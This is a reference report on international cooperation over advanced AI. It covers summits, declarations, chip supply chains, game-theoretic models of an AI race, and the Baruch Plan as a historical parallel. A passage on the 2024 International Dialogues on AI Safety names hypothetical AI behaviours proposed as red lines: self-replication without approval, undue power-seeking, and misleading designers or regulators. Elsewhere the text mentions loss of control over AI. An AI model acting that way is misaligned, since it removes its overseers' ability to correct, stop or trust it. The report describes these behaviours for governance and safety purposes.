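# International collaboration on advanced AI: what has been asked for, what states have agreed, and why they build their own

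## What counts as international collaboration on advanced AI

International collaboration on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) includes the talks, declarations, joint tests and agreements governments use to try to manage the most capable AI systems together. Researchers who expect AI to surpass humans have called for such collaboration for more than a decade. Since 2023 governments have held summits and signed declarations, and in 2026 the United States and China opened talks on AI risk. Over the same period, the leading states have put far more effort into developing their own AI capabilities than into collaboration.

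The researchers worry about misuse, such as attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon with a model's help. They also worry about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The basic reason to cooperate is that neither harm would stay inside the country where it began. States may still hesitate, mainly because one that holds back can't be sure its rivals are doing the same.

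### Advanced AI, superintelligence and "super intelligence"

Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and their expected successors. Which systems qualify changes over time, so an agreement that listed particular models would soon be out of date. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Many writers place artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly equal to a human in ability, between advanced AI and superintelligence.

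Since September 2026 the US government has used almost the same word for something much broader. An executive order by President Donald Trump requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order uses the existing definition of AI in US law, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That definition includes a program that recommends films. The order also asks for a proposed new statutory definition, so the meaning may change again. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out the clash with researchers' usage, and mentions a bill, co-sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban the development of superintelligence. If the bill were read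 with the order's definition, it would ban nearly all AI. Below, "superintelligence" always has the researchers' meaning and "super intelligence" the US government's.

By late 2026 companies were replacing their best models every few months. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba each released new flagships within a ten-day period in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta together released 12 models between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 over the year to that date, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). Anthropic reports that its Claude Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software-engineering test, compared with 62.3% for its Opus 5.5. It also reports that Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, which sets tasks on an ordinary computer desktop, and 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a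 collection of expert-written academic questions, when it may use tools. Anthropic restricts a version with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology mainly to organisations that it has verified, which gives some indication of what it believes the model can do. Use has grown too. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to the company's frontier models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold. Tom's Hardware nonetheless judges the latest models to be nowhere near superintelligence. The test scores cannot settle how far away it is, because an exam that human experts write and mark can test only up to a certain level, and a score near the maximum doesn't show how far a model's ability extends beyond that level.

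### Who holds the models and the chips

Companies build nearly all of these systems, and most of the companies are American or Chinese. Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them on their own. The United States accounted for 50 models, China for 30, South Korea for 5, and the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Hong Kong for one each. OpenAI released 19 of the models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

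The count is only a rough guide to who leads, because Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the list, picks models by hand and can include them for citations, historical importance or performance. Anthropic had only seven entries. The commercial gap is wider than the gap in model numbers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the AI revenue of China's six leading firms is about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Ownership may matter more for diplomacy, since governments mostly do not own the systems they negotiate about. To keep a promise to limit advanced AI, a government needs the legal power to restrain companies.

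The companies in turn depend on compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute comes from specialised chips, whose production depends on a few companies. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes this supply chain. The US company Nvidia designs the chips that supply over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. It sends its designs to TSMC, whose plants, mostly in Taiwan, fabricate nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC combines the processor with high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The most advanced factories also need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on silicon and are made only by the Dutch company ASML.

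A handful of governments can slow another country's AI programme by blocking sales to it. They usually do this through export controls, which are legal restrictions on sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it and several allies also restrict exports of the machines and components China could use to make its own.

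Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. China's leading chip designer, Huawei, cannot soon close the gap. In a study of the company's plans, Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much less powerful, so their combined computing power would be less than 4% of that of Nvidia's chips. The main bottleneck is memory. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. These comparisons are theoretical. In practice, Huawei partly compensates by wiring more chips into a single system, though its less mature software offsets some of that gain.

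Smuggling makes it hard to know how much computing power China has. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of computing power) had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. An agreement to limit chips would need much better evidence than outsiders can now get from trade records.

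Every other country has to decide how far to depend on the United States and China. Middle powers are states with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match either country in AI alone. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), they can keep some freedom of choice by working together. Many of them want sovereign AI, meaning AI capability that a foreign government or company cannot withdraw. How much they lose without it depends on the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two co-authors, 2026) calls this gap the "frontier premium". If it is small, a country can run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download, on its own hardware instead, but a large gap lets whoever controls the best model set terms.

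### Seven levels of cooperation

Newspapers use the word "agreement" for both a photo opportunity at a summit and a treaty with inspectors. The scale below, devised for this reference, separates agreements by what states commit to, and later sections use it to grade each one. The examples come mostly from arms control, where rivals have tried every step except the last.

| Level | What states commit to | Example from another field |
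|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks | Meeting and exchanging views | US and Soviet delegations opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in 1969, more than two years before they signed any limit. |
| 2. Shared principles | A common statement of aims or norms | In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that nobody could win a nuclear war. |
| 3. Shared evidence and joint testing | Exchanging data, or measuring something together | In 1988 US and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. |
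| 4. Warning of incidents | Telling others about a serious accident or attack | After Chernobyl, states agreed in 1986 to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could cross borders. |
| 5. Binding limits without checks | A legal duty not to do something, with no inspection | The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such weapons but provides no inspectors. |
| 6. Binding limits with verification | The same duty, plus agreed means of checking | Under a 1987 treaty the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their intermediate-range missiles and inspected each other's sites. |
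| 7. Joint development | Building and controlling the technology together | European states fund and govern CERN, a shared laboratory for particle physics. |

The forms of collaboration are listed by how much a state gives up, from least to most. Talks take a little of its officials' time. Joint testing requires it to give up some secrecy, and a duty to warn of incidents requires it to admit failures it would prefer to hide. A binding limit rules out something the state could otherwise do. Verification, which means checking that the other parties keep an agreement, lets foreigners see sites or records that the state would otherwise close to them. Joint development gives others part of the control.

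A higher grade does not mean that an agreement is more useful. A working incident channel, through which Washington and Beijing warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks, could do more good than a laboratory shared by small states that no one fears. Joint development also does not imply restraint, since partners could build superintelligence together without any limits. Some texts fit two levels, such as a declaration of principles that also sets up a testing network. The grade then depends on the states' strongest commitment, regardless of any hopes that leaders express at the signing.

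### Cooperation on what, and with whom

The scale applies to cooperation on safety, meaning efforts to understand, prevent or limit the harm that advanced AI may do. Much of what governments announce as AI cooperation has other aims. In 2026, Kazakhstan joined two new groups within about three weeks, according to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026): Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with AI supply chains, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated. It hopes to gain technology partnerships and manufacturing jobs from Pax Silica, and a voice in setting standards from the World AI Cooperation Organization. China has also given grants or loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. A state can obtain all of these benefits without accepting any limit on the AI that it or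 its partners build.

Access depends partly on price. TecAdmin lists Alibaba's Qwen4-Max at $4.50 per million output tokens (word fragments) and Claude Fable 5.2 at $40. The two are not equally capable, but a ministry with a small budget may reasonably choose the cheaper one, and that choice would be weak evidence of whose view of AI risk it shares.

Trade and research contact can also continue between states that restrict each other's access to technology. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul wants the United States to keep trading with China and to maintain some contact between the two countries' AI researchers, while limiting Chinese acquisition of technology that threatens US security. He argues that economic ties make war more costly, especially one over Taiwan. Such ties may help keep the peace, but they are not cooperation on AI safety, and some, such as chip sales,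 may speed up development of the capabilities that a safety agreement would restrain.

The choice of partners matters as much as the subject. Allies already share intelligence and trust one another's officials, so they can test models together or coordinate rules with little fear of betrayal. But an agreement among allies does not bind their rivals, and it may be aimed at them. The allied controls on chip-making machines are close and effective cooperation, and their purpose is to hold China back. Joint development can also be aimed at a rival. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, an opinion article that urges middle powers to pool their resources, offers both CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as models. CERN spread the cost of research too expensive for any one member, while European states formed Airbus to compete with American manufacturers. A shared AI laboratory could follow either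 pattern, but only the CERN pattern would reduce the pressure to race.

Cooperation between rivals is harder to arrange. It is also harder to replace when dealing with the dangers researchers describe, because the United States and China hold most of the leading models. Each side has to consider what the other will learn from working together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) weighs this risk separately for four areas of safety research. Testing whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for example, draws on information that bears on national security, and a testing partner might take that information. Rivals may therefore be unable to study a danger together even when they fully agree about it.

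### Signatures and budgets

A government can easily sign a declaration it does not mean to keep. A funded programme takes money, staff and electricity that the state could have used elsewhere, so outsiders usually learn more about a state's priorities from what it funds. Even signing a binding treaty does not prove that a state will comply. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and went on to run an enormous secret programme to develop the weapons it had renounced. Verification matters so much to people who study arms control because states can hide such programmes and their budgets.

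In this report, "national capability-building" means what a state does to have AI models, chips, data centres and skills under its own control or its companies'. Spending on it shows that the state wants those things, but not that it would refuse a limit if others accepted one. A government that fears being left behind will build while it negotiates, even if it sincerely prefers that everyone slow down. In the United States, much of the money belongs to companies, which have commercial reasons to spend it whatever the government intends. Costly policies can also change quickly. The US government tightened its chip controls in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year.

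Declarations still have some value. Their wording records what the signatories could agree on, and critics at home can quote it back to their government. A refusal to sign is informative because signing would have required so little of the government. Governments can also spend money on cooperation itself. Several have set up AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. An institute with staff, computing power and a standing arrangement to work with foreign colleagues is better evidence of intent than a declaration that promises one.

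## Before 2023: why researchers feared a race and what could prevent one

Well before governments held summits on AI, a few researchers had worked out how developers could end up building dangerous systems that none of them wanted. Suppose careful testing slows a developer down, and whoever first builds a very powerful system gains a large advantage. A developer that skips some testing gets all the benefit of the time it saves, but if its system goes badly wrong, the harm falls on everyone, including careful rivals. Each developer therefore has a reason to take more risk than the group would choose, and a careful developer that sees others pulling ahead has a reason to test less.

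Most of this pressure would disappear if customers refused to buy unsafe systems, or if second place were nearly as good as first. Governments may feel the pressure more strongly than companies, because they also fear what a rival's lead would mean in a war. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race* warns that a race between governments could make conflict between great powers more likely.

### From Good to Bostrom

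The British mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason to think that building advanced AI first could matter a great deal. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". If he was right, a developer only slightly ahead at the start could soon be far ahead.

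Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes this condition in *Superintelligence* (2014; excerpted on Bookmate), and much of his book is about how hard it might be to meet.

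Bostrom argued that a leading project might gain a large enough advantage to dominate the world. Rivals who believed this would hurry, and a leader with a competitor close behind would have little time for safety work when it needed it most. Collaboration would reduce the haste and leave more resources for safety. It would also make violent conflict less likely, let researchers share ideas about how to control AI, and spread the benefits more evenly. Most of these gains depend on the main competitors joining.

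### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument into a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

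Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The number μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when μ is large, a team gains little by cutting precautions.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the first case, no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss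 when s = μ/(en). If that number exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

The formula shows why more teams can increase the danger. When there are many teams, each has a small chance of winning, so it loses little by making its own victory less safe. The benefit of cutting precautions does not shrink in the same way.

If every team knows every capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by Δ. It would then get s − Δ from winning, compared with s(1 − e) from letting the leader win, where s is the leader's safety. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if s is greater than Δ/e. A leader with a long lead can be careful without being overtaken, but two teams that know they are level take almost no precautions. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't tell when the race is close, so they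 don't lower their safety in response.

In a middle case, each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams then act carefully, while weak ones take risks. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to all three cases at μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if no capability is known | If each team knows only its own | If all capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|
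| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity never makes the outcome worse, but the other two effects have exceptions. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because a weak team that gambles is less likely to win. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

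The model does not make a case for secrecy between states, because the information in it is about how capable a rival is. Verification would show whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and the equilibrium contains no agreements. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs. They compared the AI research of their time to the first case, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Companies that publish test scores with each new AI model are much closer to the last case.

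Later modelling supports the worry about close rivals but suggests that safety work may not always help. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase total risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

### Two states and a shared danger

Between states, the pressure to race is a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. A simple example with invented numbers illustrates what could stop this. Two states each choose to race or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. If at least one races, there is also a probability r of a catastrophe, in which case both get −6 instead.

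| A state's choice | The other state | Expected payoff to the first state | At r = 0 | At r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Holds back | 4(1 − r) − 6r = 4 − 10r | 4 | 2 |
| Hold back | Races | −6r | 0 | −1.2 |
| Race | Races | (1 − r) − 6r = 1 − 7r | 1 | −0.4 |

At r = 0, racing is better whatever the other state does. A state that races gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both states race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if both had held back. Trust doesn't help, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still do better by racing.

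When r is above 0.1, the payoff from racing alone, 4 − 10r, falls below 3, so holding back becomes the best reply to a state that holds back. Racing is still the best reply to a state that races. The choice now depends on p, the probability that the other state will hold back. At r = 0.2, holding back is worth 3p − 1.2(1 − p) and racing is worth 2p − 0.4(1 − p). The two are equal when p = 0.8/1.8, so a state should hold back if it thinks the other is at least about 44% likely to do so.

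For any r above 0.1, the required level of trust is (1 − r)/(9r), which is 63% at r = 0.15 and 11% at r = 0.5. A state that believes the danger is larger needs less trust in its rival, but some belief in the danger and some trust are both necessary.

The states may also disagree about the danger. If one puts r at 0.2 and the other at 0.05, the second will race whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it should race too, because by its own estimate it gets −0.4 by racing and −1.2 by holding back. It can therefore sincerely warn of a catastrophe while building as fast as possible. Joint testing might help by bringing the two estimates of r closer, while verification would mainly raise p.

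The example assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger, which makes it more pessimistic than it needs to be. If one racer creates a 20% risk and two create a risk above about 31%, a state should hold back even when its rival races.

Historical work on arms control makes a similar distinction. According to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), success depends on whether limits are both desirable and feasible. States judge desirability by weighing a weapon's military value against its horrors and its destabilising effects. Good inspectors will not make an agreement succeed if states do not consider its limits desirable.

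### The Baruch Plan

The best-documented attempt to prevent a race in a new technology came in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces it to warnings from scientists. In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiating. In January 1946, the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission, whose tasks included proposing how to eliminate atomic weapons.

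The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, produced in March 1946 by a US group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, argued that inspecting national programmes would not be enough. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself, leaving states with only peaceful work under licence. The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that no state would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory if the system collapsed.

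Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the Commission, kept the authority but changed the terms. The report had avoided discussing enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*. Baruch demanded guaranteed punishment for violators, which no state could block with its veto in the UN Security Council. According to the text of his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

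The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to disclose sensitive information before the United States gave up its bombs. It began with a survey of raw materials, which would have shown the Americans where Soviet uranium was. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium reserves, and that the plan asked it to show both at once. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the United States could have left the process after the early stages with valuable information and its arsenal intact.

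The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order with a draft treaty that banned atomic weapons and required states to destroy their stocks within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The US ambassador in Moscow told Washington in a telegram that he thought this was a way to avoid the main issue, inspection (Smith, 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). According to a newspaper report, Gromyko said that only cooperation among nations, not inspection, could guarantee peace (Papers Past, *Atomic Energy Control*).

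Later that year the Soviet Union softened its position on inspection, at least on paper. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, says a scientific adviser warned that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, under the Security Council, but the two sides still disagreed. In December the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the Commission reported a stalemate in May 1948, and a Soviet veto in the Security Council later stopped the majority's plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

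The US plan would have reached joint development, the highest level on the seven-level scale, but the states never agreed to more than shared principles.

The Baruch Plan might have failed even if its stages had come in a better order. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Baruch's critics considered the veto almost irrelevant. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act anyway, and the real sanction would be war. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had several causes, each sufficient on its own. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet sites to attack. Most US policymakers expected to keep their monopoly for years and worried too little about an arms race, and Stalin appears not to have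 feared one either. In the two-state example, both r and p were low.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about governing AI, and found that many use it to identify what would not work. One of these warnings that applies well to AI is that if a plan asks the weaker side to open up while the stronger keeps its lead, it will look like an attempt to make that lead permanent. China could raise this objection to any proposal that froze computing power at current levels, much as the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan.

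The physical comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker. Advanced AI needs specialised chips as a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and modern proposals for verification often start from the chips. But chips aren't radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect. Anyone who obtains a trained model can also copy it. Companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology. AI is already useful throughout the economy, so giving up even part of it is expensive.

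The two cases differ even more in how widely people believe in the danger. By 1946 everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, while the evidence that people could lose control of an AI system still comes largely from theory and tests. But a bomb doesn't escape from the country that builds it. If the researchers are right about loss of control, a state that wins the race could be among the victims. Governments that believe the researchers therefore have a selfish reason for restraint that the United States lacked in 1946.

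Timing an agreement is also difficult. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, argue that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Rivals of similar strength may find it easier to agree on equal limits. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, rivals take the greatest risks when they are closely matched and know it, so the best time to negotiate could also be when failure is most dangerous.

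*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This history should lower expectations for a far-reaching AI treaty, though there have been few such technologies, and none was thought likely to act against its owner.

### The first national strategies

While researchers discussed how to avoid a race, governments began to write plans for leading in AI. Canada published the first national strategy in March 2017, mostly to fund research and keep scientists in the country. That July, China's State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Its goals were for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more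 than 1 trillion yuan. The plan also called for international cooperation on AI laws and rules, but set no comparable targets for this.

In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles for trustworthy AI. The G20, which includes China, endorsed principles based on them a few weeks later. These were shared principles, the second level of the scale, and did not require anyone to limit the most capable systems. The United Kingdom's 2021 AI strategy said the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously, which was unusual at the time, but its main aim was to make the country an AI power.

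Congress set up the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, under the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not ready to compete, and cited China's ambition to overtake it within a decade. It asked for $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research by 2026, and wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, partly by coordinating export controls with allies. As the security dilemma would predict, China's plan for its own development had become part of the American case for building faster and holding China back.

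The same report recommended that the United States hold talks with China and Russia about the risk that military AI could escalate a crisis, and that all three commit to letting only humans authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Washington imposed chip controls on China in October 2022, before the two governments had held any official talks devoted to AI.

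## 2023 and 2024: public warnings, the first summits and the first agreements

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the United States imposed its chip controls on China, and advanced AI became front-page news and drew the attention of heads of government. GPT-4, a much more capable model, followed in March 2023. Researchers who had discussed the danger of a race mostly with one another began to warn the public about it. By the end of 2024, governments had held two summits on AI safety and opened a treaty for signature, and American and Chinese officials had met once in Geneva to discuss the risks.

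### Two public warnings

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every important developer. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. The signatories also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large stocks of computing power, and pay for safety research. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they did not want to end AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale.

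More than 1,100 people had signed the open letter by 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also signed, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The number of signatories eventually passed 30,000, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

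No leading company paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-4's successor, but thought the letter lacked technical detail about what should stop. Musk had already founded his own AI company, xAI, which released its first model that November. As in the race model, a company that stopped alone would have fallen behind its competitors, and nobody could check that everyone had stopped. Timnit Gebru and three co-authors rejected the letter's premise, arguing that talk of future machines drew attention away from harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers.

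The letter had more influence on politicians. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act cited it when they called for a world summit on advanced AI.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, says in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time Altman signed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but no Meta executive did, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*. The Decoder's *Existential risk* reported that leading Chinese scientists also signed.

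The sentence probably won such wide support because it required so little. It contains no law, institution or limit, so a company could sign it and still start a larger training run. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, went further in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, where he wanted governments to put as much effort into AI as they had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

Within weeks, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that his country would host a summit on AI safety. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the US government, along with the results of their safety tests. This was close to the tracking that the pause letter had requested, but Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

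### Three institutions to copy

Neither warning described an international body that might carry out its aims. During 2023, researchers and company heads proposed several such bodies, most of them modelled on institutions that governments already knew.

In May 2023, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that efforts to build superintelligence would probably need an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The new authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment for every project above some threshold of capability or computing power. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the idea in June. If states accepted such an authority, they would reach level 6 of the seven-level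 scale, binding limits with verification.

The main objection is that the IAEA checks promises states have already made. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and inspectors compare each country's nuclear material with its records. States have made no equivalent promise about AI, so inspectors would have nothing to enforce. The IAEA also has limited power in the United States and China, where an AI agency would need it most. As recognised nuclear powers, they let it inspect only civilian sites that they choose to offer. An AI agency that left out their most advanced projects would miss most of the danger.

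CERN inspired two rather different proposals. In April 2023, the investor Ian Hogarth, who soon afterwards took charge of the UK government's AI taskforce, suggested that governments confine work on the most powerful systems to one highly secure facility and forbid it everywhere else. In July, Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and co-authors described something much less drastic, an international project that would do only safety research, with plenty of computing power and access to companies' best models. They warned that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that have the most advanced systems. Companies might also refuse to let outsiders study their models, for fear of leaks.

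CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. Its members can share a laboratory easily because none of them fears what the others will learn there. A joint laboratory for advanced AI would produce knowledge with great military and commercial value, so its members would have to agree on who could use it. Unless they also closed their national projects, the laboratory would be another competitor in the race. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does, but as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive.

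In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC has scientists assess published research but does no research of its own, and governments approve the summary line by line. With an equivalent for AI, states that disagree about how dangerous AI is would at least share a body of evidence, which corresponds to level 3. The obvious objection is that an IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, while companies replace their best models every few months. Those companies also hold much of the evidence about AI and have not published it.

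Governments acted on the IPCC idea almost at once, perhaps because it required them to give up so little. At the first summit they agreed to a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio, as a minister told the UK Parliament. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the full report, renamed the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025. Thirty countries, including China, nominated experts to advise on it, as did the EU and the UN. Bengio's team avoided the slowest part of the IPCC's procedure, in which governments approve the text line by line. By the end of 2024 no government had put forward a treaty to create an IAEA or a CERN for advanced AI.

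### Chinese and Western scientists agree on red lines

In October 2023, Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and two leading Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in England to find out what researchers in China and the West could agree on in detail. The participants asked leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund outside safety research in at least the same proportion.

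In Beijing in March 2024 the group went further and proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions to increase its own power unduly;
- substantially help anyone to make weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to do any of these things.

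The rule against misleading designers supports the other four, since a test proves little if the system can deceive the people running it. At a third meeting, in Venice that September, the scientists discussed enforcement. They wanted developers to show that their models did not cross the lines, states to prepare together for AI emergencies, and funders to support research on verification.

The scientists spoke only for themselves, so their statements don't count as state commitments. They do show that highly regarded Chinese experts shared the worry about loss of control. Some of the group's ideas also appeared in government texts. Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers at the Seoul summit listed autonomous replication and help with chemical or biological weapons among the capabilities that could pose severe risks, but did not prohibit either. The dialogues continued after 2024,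 with a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The first AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. The United States and China both signed, although Washington had tightened its chip controls on China two weeks earlier to slow the country's AI development.

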